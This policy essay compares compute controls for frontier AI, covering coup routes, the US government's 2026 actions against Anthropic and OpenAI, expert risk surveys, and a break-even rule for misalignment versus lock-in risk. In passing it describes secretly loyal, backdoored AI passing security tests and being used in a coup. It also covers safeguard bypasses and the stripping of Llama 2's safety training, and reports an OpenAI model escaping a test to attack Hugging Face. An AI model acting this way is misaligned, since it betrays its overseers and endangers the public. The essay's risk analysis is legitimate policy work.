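*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three routes by which a very small group could turn such advantages into control of a country. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle.

- Open loyalty: a head of government replaces soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that person.
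- Hidden loyalty: somebody who helps to build an AI system secretly trains it to serve them. It passes its security tests, the army adopts it, and it later takes part in a coup.
- Exclusive access: a few people in a company or government have systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning or designing weapons, and use them to gain power.

Compute controls would affect these routes very differently.

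| Control | Open loyalty | Hidden loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and licensing | Little effect if the government's own systems are exempt | Helps only if inspectors examine the training itself | Reports could expose it, but licences could leave fewer developers |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Little effect | Little effect | Could reveal a large secret project on rented chips |
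| Location tracking for exported chips | Little effect | Little effect | Hinders some foreign projects, but no American ones |
| Off-switch held by one government | Assists a leader, who can disable opponents' chips | Could stop a disloyal system after somebody discovers it | Assists the government that holds it |
| Off-switch with independent keyholders | Could block it | Could stop a disloyal system after somebody discovers it | Could block it |
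| Worldwide cap on training | Blocks it only if existing models aren't good enough | Blocks it only if existing models aren't good enough | Blocks it unless somebody trains a model in secret |

Hidden loyalty is the hardest risk here for compute controls to prevent. A regulator can't tell whom a model will obey by counting the FLOP used to train it, and a developer could add the loyalty during fine-tuning with little compute. Licensing could make the consequences worse by reducing the number of developers. If a country had only two left, a hidden loyalty in one company's models might affect half of the army's software.

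People worry most about open loyalty when governments use it, and the milder controls do little to prevent that. A president who wanted an obedient automated police force could buy the chips legally and register all of them. Of the controls in the table, only the off-switch could help or stop that president, depending on who controls it.

### How a seizure of power could last

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that automated armies and bureaucracies would also protect a regime after a coup, because they would not desert it. Human loyalty fades as supporters age and new ones replace them, but a regime could store its AI officials' values and copy them unchanged. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries in roughly this way, though people still have to interpret them.

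Advanced AI might also let people make commitments that last indefinitely. For example, two governments could build a treaty into their automated armies so that neither could break it. Such a treaty would help keep the peace, but it would equally help two dictators who had agreed to leave each other alone.

A temporary lead could become permanent through growth alone. In ordinary exponential growth, a country that is one step ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what happens if AI makes the growth rate itself rise, so that the size of an economy at time *t* is e^(t²). If one economy is a single step further along this curve than another, the ratio between them is:

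**e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)**

The leader is about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. This is a toy example, and nobody knows whether economies will grow like that. But it shows how a company or country could become dominant by starting first, without a coup or any change in the law.

### What Washington did in 2026

Events in the United States show how much control a government can have over AI without a compute law. In Leicht's account, officials tell developers they would like to be involved in decisions about security. Developers agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. Nobody finds out whether the officials had the authority to insist, and the government's control grows a little with each scare.

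The government's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use any AI it bought "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The following month, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

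On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

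The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a later Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026). Anthropic considered the bypass minor and said other public models could find the same software flaws. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

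Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its promises. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", and the power had worked without any special hardware in the chips.

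Commerce used export law, so Leicht is wrong to say that no legal authority exists at this stage. But the outcome fits his prediction that officials overreach, partly retreat and keep some of what they gained. The ban lasted 18 days, but Anthropic's promises extend to models it hasn't built yet.

OpenAI's experience fits the account better. In late June two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. It released the model more widely on 9 July, after more government tests. A White House official said that "no such permission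 is required or granted", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That may be legally correct, but OpenAI may have felt pressure to comply after seeing what had just happened to Anthropic.

### The executive order and the NSA

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, before either dispute over a release. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies use classified tests to measure how well a model could attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

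Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that classification could let officials widen or narrow their review without telling the public. A developer might not know how capable a model must be to come under review, and journalists would struggle to tell whether the government had treated two companies alike.

The order does not let the government decide whether to release a model, although Leicht describes the 30 days as time for that decision. The section on frontier models states only that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. This is a weaker protection than the ban on mandatory licensing that the White House official described to Axios in July. Other powers remain in place, and Commerce used one ten days after Trump signed the order.

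Leicht is right that the order gives the NSA a central role, but civilian agencies still matter. The Treasury helps design the scheme, and a civilian centre in the Commerce Department tested GPT-5.6. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to different weaknesses: a major developer could decline to take part, and federal records about models could attract attackers. It also describes a 5 June memorandum in which the president tells security agencies to work with industry so that their staff have the most advanced models.

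Together, the order and the memorandum could give security agencies the strongest systems before the public has them. There is a good reason for this mild form of exclusive access, since defenders need time to repair software before attackers get the same tools. It would become much more dangerous if the government's head start grew from weeks to years.

### Promises and auditors

The administration has since relied on voluntary commitments. In early August it reviewed a testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), but Leicht reports that the administration refused to publish it. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that the name follows an executive order of the same day, which told agencies to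 call all AI "Super Intelligence".

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, two of the biggest spenders on compute, aren't among the six companies.

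Auditors could make it harder for a company's leaders to hide a dangerous project or give themselves special access. But they could also strengthen the White House's informal control over companies, if companies agreed to each new request in order to stay on good terms with it. A voluntary promise gives the public little protection against this, because officials can change what they ask for without going through Congress.

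### More data about users

The restrictions on Fable 5 also encouraged surveillance. Anthropic already required 30-day retention of customer data for the model to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It has now also agreed to report malicious activity to the government. Both steps have a clear security purpose, but together they create a store of people's requests to an AI system and a reporting channel from the company to the authorities.

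A ban based on nationality also gives developers a reason to identify their users. Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that wanted to keep its American customers during the next such ban could start checking every user's passport. Those checks would cover far more people than Egan and Heim's identity checks.

An identity check on large cloud customers would therefore add little surveillance in a country where AI companies already keep users' conversations and may soon verify their identities. An off-switch would expand government power more, because it could stop a foreign company from running a copy of a model it already has on its own chips, which export controls on the model can't do. A training licence would also give the government a new power, since its actions in 2026 delayed or withdrew finished models but did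 not stop anybody from training them.

### Would a statute restrain officials?

One reading of the events of 2026 is that Congress should replace this improvised control with a law. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and open statutory process. A law could require officials to give written reasons and allow a judge to review them. It could also help outsiders tell a safety decision from a political one. After the Fable 5 order, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the government was punishing Anthropic or being extremely hawkish about national security. Leicht wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, even an imperfect one, so that officials hesitate before acting alone.

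The opposite reading is that a law would give the same officials a stronger tool. The harshest action of the summer already rested on a law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives Commerce its export powers and exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of government agencies. OpenAI could, at least in theory, have refused the request behind the milder restriction on GPT-5.6, but a company that refuses a statutory order breaks the law.

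Both readings are plausible because each applies to a different kind of law. A statute would restrain officials if it limited the powers they already have. If it only added a new power to block models, officials could choose between the new procedure and the export controls, and would be tempted to use whichever had fewer safeguards. Likewise, a compute licensing law with judicial review would do little to protect a developer if Commerce could still shut down its business by letter.

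### Laws written after a disaster

Doing nothing now may also lead to harsher controls later. If an AI system shut down hospitals or helped someone start an epidemic, legislators would want to act within weeks. Leicht cites as a warning the USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act let investigators obtain business records for terrorism cases, and the NSA later used that provision to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress ended the programme in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. Some of the Act's surveillance powers were due to expire, but Congress made most of those permanent in 2006.

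A hurried compute law could be especially bad for privacy, because legislators wouldn't wait for engineers to finish less intrusive technology. They could order data centres to close or make every cloud company hand over its customer records.

This argument supports an early law only if that law makes a disaster less likely or the response less extreme. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a visible AI disaster, and a 10% chance that the emergency law after it leads to lock-in. The risk by this route is 3%. An early law might add a 0.5% risk of its own, reduce the chance of a disaster to 25% and, by giving officials a tested procedure, reduce the chance that the response leads to lock-in to 6%:

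**0.5% + (25% × 6%) = 2%**

If the early law had no effect on the response, the total would be 0.5% + (25% × 10%) = 3%, and the law would bring no benefit in this respect.

Leicht reports that an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The White House responded with voluntary commitments, not an emergency law. That response is a reason to doubt that every alarming incident leads straight to harsh controls, though a disaster with many deaths might produce a very different reaction. An early law also can't bind a frightened Congress, which could keep the law's registers and enforcement powers while repealing the limits on their use.

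## Comparing the sizes of the risks

The examples so far have mostly used invented probabilities. Researchers have asked experts for real estimates, but few of their questions match the choice a government would face over compute controls.

### A survey that covers both dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks, including misalignment and the centralisation of power. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

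For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this twice, first assuming no new measures against AI risks and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The table gives the average probability they assigned to catastrophic harm, the worst level, for five of the risks.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
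|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The one-point gap between power centralisation and misalignment is too small to rank them. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation alone runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. Experts also rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, 80 for power centralisation and 125 for misalignment, so the two figures come from partly different groups.

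The breadth of the definition of "catastrophic" is a bigger problem. An outcome qualified if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or produced "authoritarian lock-in". An expert could therefore give misalignment a high figure while expecting a very expensive accident that nearly everyone survives. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be better grouped with 100 million deaths than with one million. Their definition of power centralisation also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could do enormous harm without making any government permanent.

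So the 18% is not an estimate of lock-in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that concentrated power leads to permanent disempowerment only if the usual ways of correcting it, such as courts and elections, also fail.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask about compute controls, so the falls from 18% to 11% and from 17% to 9% should not be treated as the effect of such controls. They described the pragmatic measures in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined training licences and another a privacy law. They also did not ask about the measures' side effects, which matter most for a comparison of risks.

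The panel may be more worried than AI experts in general, since some members nominated themselves. The members are also specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters. Their answers are still useful evidence that people who study these dangers take both seriously, but the answers are too crude to show which risk a government should accept more of.

### Forecasts of larger disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined catastrophe much more strictly, as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Its panel answered in May and June 2026 under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

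| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also estimated the chance of an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62% by 2050, so much of the apparent conflict with the Delphi figures comes from the difference in thresholds.

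Experts also forecast a higher political risk if AI progress is rapid. Under that assumption, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without it, the median forecast was that about as many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian as are today. This is not a forecast of lock-in either, because authoritarian governments can fall. But it suggests that the two dangers tend to grow together, and that a control that slows AI progress might reduce both.

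In another survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated in 2023 the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When the audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question, the median was about 50%, but people who go to a talk on AI risk are probably more worried to begin with. The wording may also mix the two dangers, since someone could count a permanent human dictatorship as disempowerment.

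Individual estimates vary even more. Scher and colleagues quote 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both for a loosely described catastrophe. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, repeats a report that an OpenAI employee put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives estimates from 241 models, but the models learned from human writing, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence.

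Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which the median date for the full automation of labour was more than 69 years later than the date for machines able to do most human jobs.

### How likely is a lasting world tyranny?

Estimates of lock-in are much rarer. The economist Bryan Caplan offered one in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raise it to 25% if it falls to one.

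Spread evenly over the 1,000 years, a 5% risk is about 1 in 4,000 for any five-year period, roughly 700 times smaller than the Delphi figure for power centralisation. The two estimates are compatible, because a regime that rules the whole world for a millennium is far more extreme than most outcomes the Delphi experts could count. Caplan also described his number as guesswork, and he wrote long before today's AI.

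His conditional figures are more informative than the 5%. In a draft on Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if it manages succession, and that contact with freer countries can demoralise its future leaders. This argument counts heavily against a world government, but much less against a treaty like MIRI's, which leaves rival powers in place.

### The break-even rule

None of these estimates is enough on its own to judge whether a control is worthwhile, but they can be used in a simple test. The test sets the harm of a misalignment catastrophe at 1 and the harm of lock-in at *r*, so if *r* is 5, lock-in is five times as bad.

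Now suppose that a control does three things:

- It removes 2 percentage points of risk from a misalignment catastrophe.
- It adds *x* points of lock-in risk, because somebody may abuse it.
- It removes *y* points of lock-in risk, by delaying the powerful AI that a permanent tyranny would need.

Under the general formula for comparing risks, the net change in expected harm is *r*(*x* − *y*) − 2. The control helps if that number is negative, which means:

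**2 > r(x − y)**

If *y* is at least as large as *x*, the control passes the test however bad lock-in would be. Otherwise it passes only if *r* is below 2 ÷ (*x* − *y*). The inputs in this table are illustrative. A negative result means the control reduces expected harm.

| *x* | *y* | Result if *r* = 0.5 | Result if *r* = 1 | Result if *r* = 5 | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | +3 | 2 |
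| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 | +13 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | +8 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −2.5 | −3 | −7 | None |

The last row is the case that MIRI's argument needs, because there the delay prevents more lock-in risk than the control adds.

Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 by two percentage points is a large effect. On the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median figures, a control would have to remove a fifth of the risk to achieve this if progress is rapid, and all of it if progress is slow. If someone instead puts the risk at 50%, the control would have to remove only a twenty-fifth of it. People can therefore agree about how a control works and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

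A mild control can pass with a reduction much smaller than two points, because the test depends on the ratio of the effects. A reporting duty that removes only 0.1 points of misalignment risk still passes at *r* = 5 if it adds less than 0.02 points of lock-in risk.

The value of *x* should include the risk that people misuse an aligned system that the control helped them build. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that even an aligned system would give the people controlling it more power than anyone can be trusted with. Suppose a control prevents a takeover by giving developers time to build a superintelligence that obeys them, and they then have a 50% chance of using it to seize permanent power. Removing the 2 points of misalignment risk would then add 1 point to *x*, which at *r* = 1 halves the benefit, even if no official abuses the control itself.

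The rule also leaves out war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that an AI race between the United States and China could start a war, because each would fear being overtaken and might hand more military decisions to machines. A control that slowed both countries could reduce this danger, but one meant to keep the United States ahead might increase it, as might a treaty enforced with air strikes. A fuller calculation would need a separate term for the probability and size of a war.

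### How bad is lock-in?

People who agree on every probability can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about *r*. A simplified calculation separates the reasons. Assume that a misalignment catastrophe means extinction, that the population would otherwise stay constant for *T* years, and that a free society returns after *D* years of tyranny. Let *w* be the value of an average life under the tyranny. A value of 1 means as good as a life in a free society, 0 means no better than never existing, and a negative number means worse than that. Then:

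**r = D(1 − w) ÷ T**

| View | Share of the future under tyranny | *w* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyranny lasts 1,000 years out of a million | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.0008 |
| Permanent, but life is half as good | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permanent, and life is no better than never existing | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Permanent, with terrible suffering | 100% | −4 | 5 |

*Extinction against survival.* The best argument that extinction is worse is that it leaves nobody to recover. Even brutal regimes usually leave most of their subjects alive. Caplan notes that the Khmer Rouge had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime, and that 75% of Cambodians were still alive after three years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the deaths under twentieth-century totalitarian regimes at over 100 million in less than a century. At a million deaths a year, it would take about 8,000 years to kill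 as many people as are alive now. A world regime could kill more people than those regimes did, but the case for a high *r* has to rest mainly on how people would live and for how long.

*Duration and recovery.* In the first row of the table, *r* is so small that no increase in lock-in risk could outweigh the 2 points of benefit. On this calculation, a tyranny that ends therefore matters little if humanity has a million years ahead of it. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year lasts a century on average. With *w* at 0, *r* exceeds 0.5 only if the yearly chance of collapse is below about 1 in 600,000.

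No human government has come close to that kind of stability, but past regimes may have ended for reasons that would no longer apply. The "deep question," according to Caplan, is whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years because it lost a war, and a world government would have no foreign enemies to lose to. Automated soldiers and officials might remove the other usual causes of collapse. Even after a long tyranny ended, a free society might never fully return if the regime had changed what people value or used up the resources they needed to rebuild.

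This argument changes for somebody who cares mainly about people alive today. On that view, a tyranny that lasts a century is as bad as a permanent one, because those people won't outlive either. *T* and *D* both cover the rest of those people's lives, so *r* is 1 − *w*. Giving less weight to distant generations can therefore make a temporary tyranny count for more relative to extinction.

*Futures worse than extinction.* Like thedavidsj, Caplan wondered whether permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, quoting the world "of fear and treachery and torment" in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The best argument that it would be is that extinction takes away good lives, while a cruel regime could add terrible ones without limit. A reasonable objection is that most rulers want obedience more than misery, and a ruler with machines to do all the work might have little reason to mistreat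 people. That makes a very high *r* less likely but doesn't exclude it. If lock-in has a 5% chance of leading to a future with *r* = 100, that possibility alone adds 5 to the average *r*.

A misaligned system might also leave people alive but powerless. That outcome would usually be less bad than extinction, which would raise *r* because the harm from misalignment is its denominator. If the average misalignment catastrophe were half as bad as extinction, every *r* in the table would double.

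A defensible *r* could therefore range from almost zero to well above 1. Anyone who uses a single value should explain how long they expect the tyranny to last, because that assumption can change the answer a thousandfold.

### Precaution on both sides

Broughel argues that "better safe than sorry", a natural rule when nobody trusts the probabilities, gives no guidance when acting and waiting are both risky. For example, European regulation may have delayed golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by as much as ten years, and people went without it in the meantime. He also describes a global totalitarian regime as an existential threat in its own right, and warns that a pause on AI could restrain careful developers while reckless ones carry on.

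Broughel's default is resilience, which means letting a richer society adapt to risks as they appear. He supports this with eight scenarios. Resilience is clearly the better choice in four of them, and prevention is clearly better in none. But the scenarios aren't equally likely, so counting them proves little. He also leaves the choice open where a risk is existential and prevention is cheap, which is where the case for prevention is strongest. Elsewhere he accepts strict oversight of harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, so he disagrees with supporters of a cap mainly about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

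In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan makes a related argument from history. He says that few problems turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time, and that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, though he adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over that danger. His argument is a good warning about emergency powers, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because only a species that has survived so far can look back over its history.

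### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) shows how small probabilities can dominate an expected-value calculation. If humanity lasts another million years with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years, there will be 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

A supporter of compute controls could use this reasoning to justify almost any measure, and an opponent could use it to reject almost any measure. If *r* = 1, a one-in-a-million chance that a register of chips leads to permanent tyranny also counts as a loss of 100 million lives. If an analyst guesses that the register removes 1.1 millionths of extinction risk and adds 0.9 millionths of lock-in risk, it seems to save 20 million lives. If the analyst reverses the two guesses, it seems to lose 20 million, and the analyst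 could have no evidence that distinguishes 0.9 millionths from 1.1.

Broughel would respond to such arguments by demanding evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution works. Nobody can provide direct evidence of an extinction before it happens, so this demand, taken literally, would rule out precautions against any unprecedented disaster. Asking for evidence about each step of the argument is more reasonable. Researchers can test whether models deceive their users, and historians can check how often governments have kept emergency powers. A danger supported by several such findings deserves more weight than one that is merely possible.

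An analyst can also test a control against a range of guesses. Suppose the analyst thinks that a reporting duty removes between 0.05 and 0.5 points of misalignment risk and adds at most 0.005 points of lock-in risk, and that *r* is no higher than 5. Even in the worst case, the benefit of 0.05 points exceeds the harm of 0.025 points (0.005 × 5), so the duty helps throughout the range. For a severe control, the analyst might guess a benefit of 0.5 to 4 points and an added lock-in risk of 0.1 to 3 points, with the same limit on *r*. The result could range from a large gain to a net harm of 14.5 points. A single estimate from the middle of that range would hide this uncertainty.

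### The value of being able to change course

A government that is unsure can try to learn more before making a decision that is hard to reverse. Suppose a severe control would add lock-in risk worth 4 points of harm. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous enough for the control to remove 6 points of misalignment risk, and that otherwise it would remove none. Adopting the control today would remove 3 points on average but add 4.

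If the government could first find out which case is true, it would adopt the control only in the dangerous one, gaining 2 points half the time, or 1 point on average. Cheap and reversible steps, such as counting chips or requiring reports on large training runs, are valuable partly because they might show which case is true.

Reversible steps also take time. If the delay meant that the control could remove only 4 of the 6 points, the average gain from waiting would fall to zero. And if officials learned nothing from the early steps about how dangerous AI is, the government would face the same choice later with fewer options. Reversible steps work best when officials decide in advance what they hope to learn and which findings would make them go further.

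### The six cases side by side

The second column covers only the risk from misaligned AI, although some of the controls have other purposes.

| Case | Misalignment risk reduced | Main countervailing risk | Reversibility | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and licensing | Little from reports alone, more from licences | Licences could entrench the leading firms | Reports are easy to end. Firms that a licence kept out may not come back | Fair on market effects, from Europe's privacy law. Weak on safety |
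| Identity checks on cloud customers | Modest, and mostly for rented chips | Function creep as the threshold falls | The rule is easy to repeal, but copied records remain | Good on costs in banking, which is only a partial match |
| Location tracking for exported chips | Small and indirect | Wider monitoring and pressure on foreign buyers | Fairly easy, except for stored data | Good on smuggling and feasibility. Weak on misalignment |
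| Off-switches and built-in licences | Possibly large, but not for years | Coercion by whoever holds the keys | Hard, because the mechanism stays in the chips | Weak: designs, components and simulations |
| Worldwide cap on training | Largest, if countries obey it | Lock-in, and growing surveillance of researchers | Hard, especially for small countries | Weak: a draft treaty and nuclear comparisons |
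| No new compute law | None directly | Unchecked power in companies or the executive, or a harsh law after a disaster | A law can still follow, but nobody can undo a catastrophe | Good on events in 2026. Weak on coups and lock-in |

The evidence is weakest for the two controls that could change the risks most, and the dispute over *r* matters only for those two. With high thresholds and limited data, the first three controls probably add so little lock-in risk that even a high *r* would not reverse the result.

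A government that alone holds the keys to an off-switch can exempt its own chips, so the switch may do nothing to delay the AI that a tyrant would need, and *y* is close to zero. A cap that binds governments as well as companies could make *y* large. For someone who thinks lock-in is worse than extinction, a short and well-enforced cap could pass the test while a switch controlled by one government fails it. The comparison reverses if the rulers secretly break the cap, or if it lasts so long that the yearly risks in *x* add up to more than the benefit.

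## Safeguards and what they cost

The break-even rule can also test a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard removes *s* points of the lock-in risk that a control adds, but weakens the control so that it prevents *g* fewer points of misalignment risk. If lock-in is *r* times as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, the safeguard is worth having when:

**r × s > g**

A rule that removes 1 point of lock-in risk and gives up 0.5 points of protection passes at *r* = 1 and fails at *r* = 0.3. A risk-superior move gives up no protection, so it passes at any value of *r*.

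Sastry and colleagues suggest five guardrails for compute policy:

1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and chips that aren't meant for AI.
2. Use methods and technologies that protect privacy.
3. Control compute only to prevent harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.
4. Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
5. Put limits and fair procedures into the controls, by statute if possible.

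Limiting the purpose of the controls does not weaken protection against misalignment, because misalignment is the kind of harm they could still be used to prevent. The limit would stop officials from using a chip register to pursue, say, tax fraud. The other safeguards are harder to judge.

### Leaving small computers alone

Excluding consumer hardware keeps a rule for AI companies from becoming surveillance of everyone with a computer. It also leaves nearly all chips outside the rule. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were data-centre AI chips.

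The exclusion leaves some dangers from misuse uncovered. For $200 and with a single graphics processor, researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published, and it then answered most harmful requests. No rule about large data centres would have stopped them. The exclusion weakens protection against misalignment only a little as long as a dangerous system needs an enormous training run, but this loss grows each year as algorithms improve. Sastry and colleagues accept that "ungovernable" compute will eventually be enough for risky abilities, and want society to use its larger machines to prepare defences before then.

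If laptops and gaming chips are excluded only in law, a legislature can repeal the exclusion. If manufacturers also leave licensing hardware out of them, a later government can't switch them off remotely and would have to wait years for people to replace them.

Annual reviews can widen a rule as easily as narrow it. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing governments to regulate AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose letting an agency update the definition of which models a rule covers, because a fixed definition can quickly become outdated. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. But an agency with the power to update the definition could also gradually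 extend identity checks to small customers. A statute could let the agency move the threshold freely above a fixed floor and require a legislative vote to go below it. This would slow the response if a small model turned out to be dangerous while the legislature was deadlocked.

### Checking a run without reading it

An "information barrier" is meant to let nuclear inspectors confirm that a container holds a warhead without learning how the warhead works. A sealed instrument measures the radiation, compares it with agreed values and shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such systems between 1996 and 2002 but never used them under an inspection agreement. The host has to trust that the instrument leaks no secrets, and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged it to show green.

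Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed something similar for AI training.

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. It records a hash of the copy, a short code that would come out differently if even one number changed. Because the timing is random, the owner can't swap in fake weights beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data in order, the settings and full copies of the weights at intervals. Inspectors receive only hashes of it.
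3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer must match each one to a transcript.
4. The developer loads the transcript into a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats a few short stretches of the training to see whether the results match the saved weights, then tests whether the run obeyed the rules. The inspectors see the verdict but not the data.

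Sampling makes this much cheaper than it sounds. Suppose each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. After 30 days, about 95% of the chips in a forbidden run will have taken at least one. If the run used a share *u* of the owner's chips, the number that inspectors must check for a 90% chance of finding a snapshot is:

**n = ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.95u)**

If the run used 5% of the chips, 48 checks are enough, whether the owner has ten thousand chips or a million. If it used 0.5%, about 480 are needed. Snapshots from before the run crossed the legal threshold are not evidence of a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold.

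Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed a world stock of chips equivalent to 30 million H100s, more than the roughly 20 million that existed at the end of 2025. But a lower threshold requires more inspectors, and enforcing the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's treaty would take about 2,300.

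Shavit admits that the scheme has gaps. Nobody has a proven way to detect a forged transcript, particularly if a government is willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run, and Ansari still listed this as a research problem in April 2026. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The chips used for AI training also run climate simulations, and without a reliable way to tell the two uses apart, the scheme would have to exempt some chips. Inspectors might catch a run only after it had finished, when the owner could already copy the model, although a lower trigger would give earlier warning.

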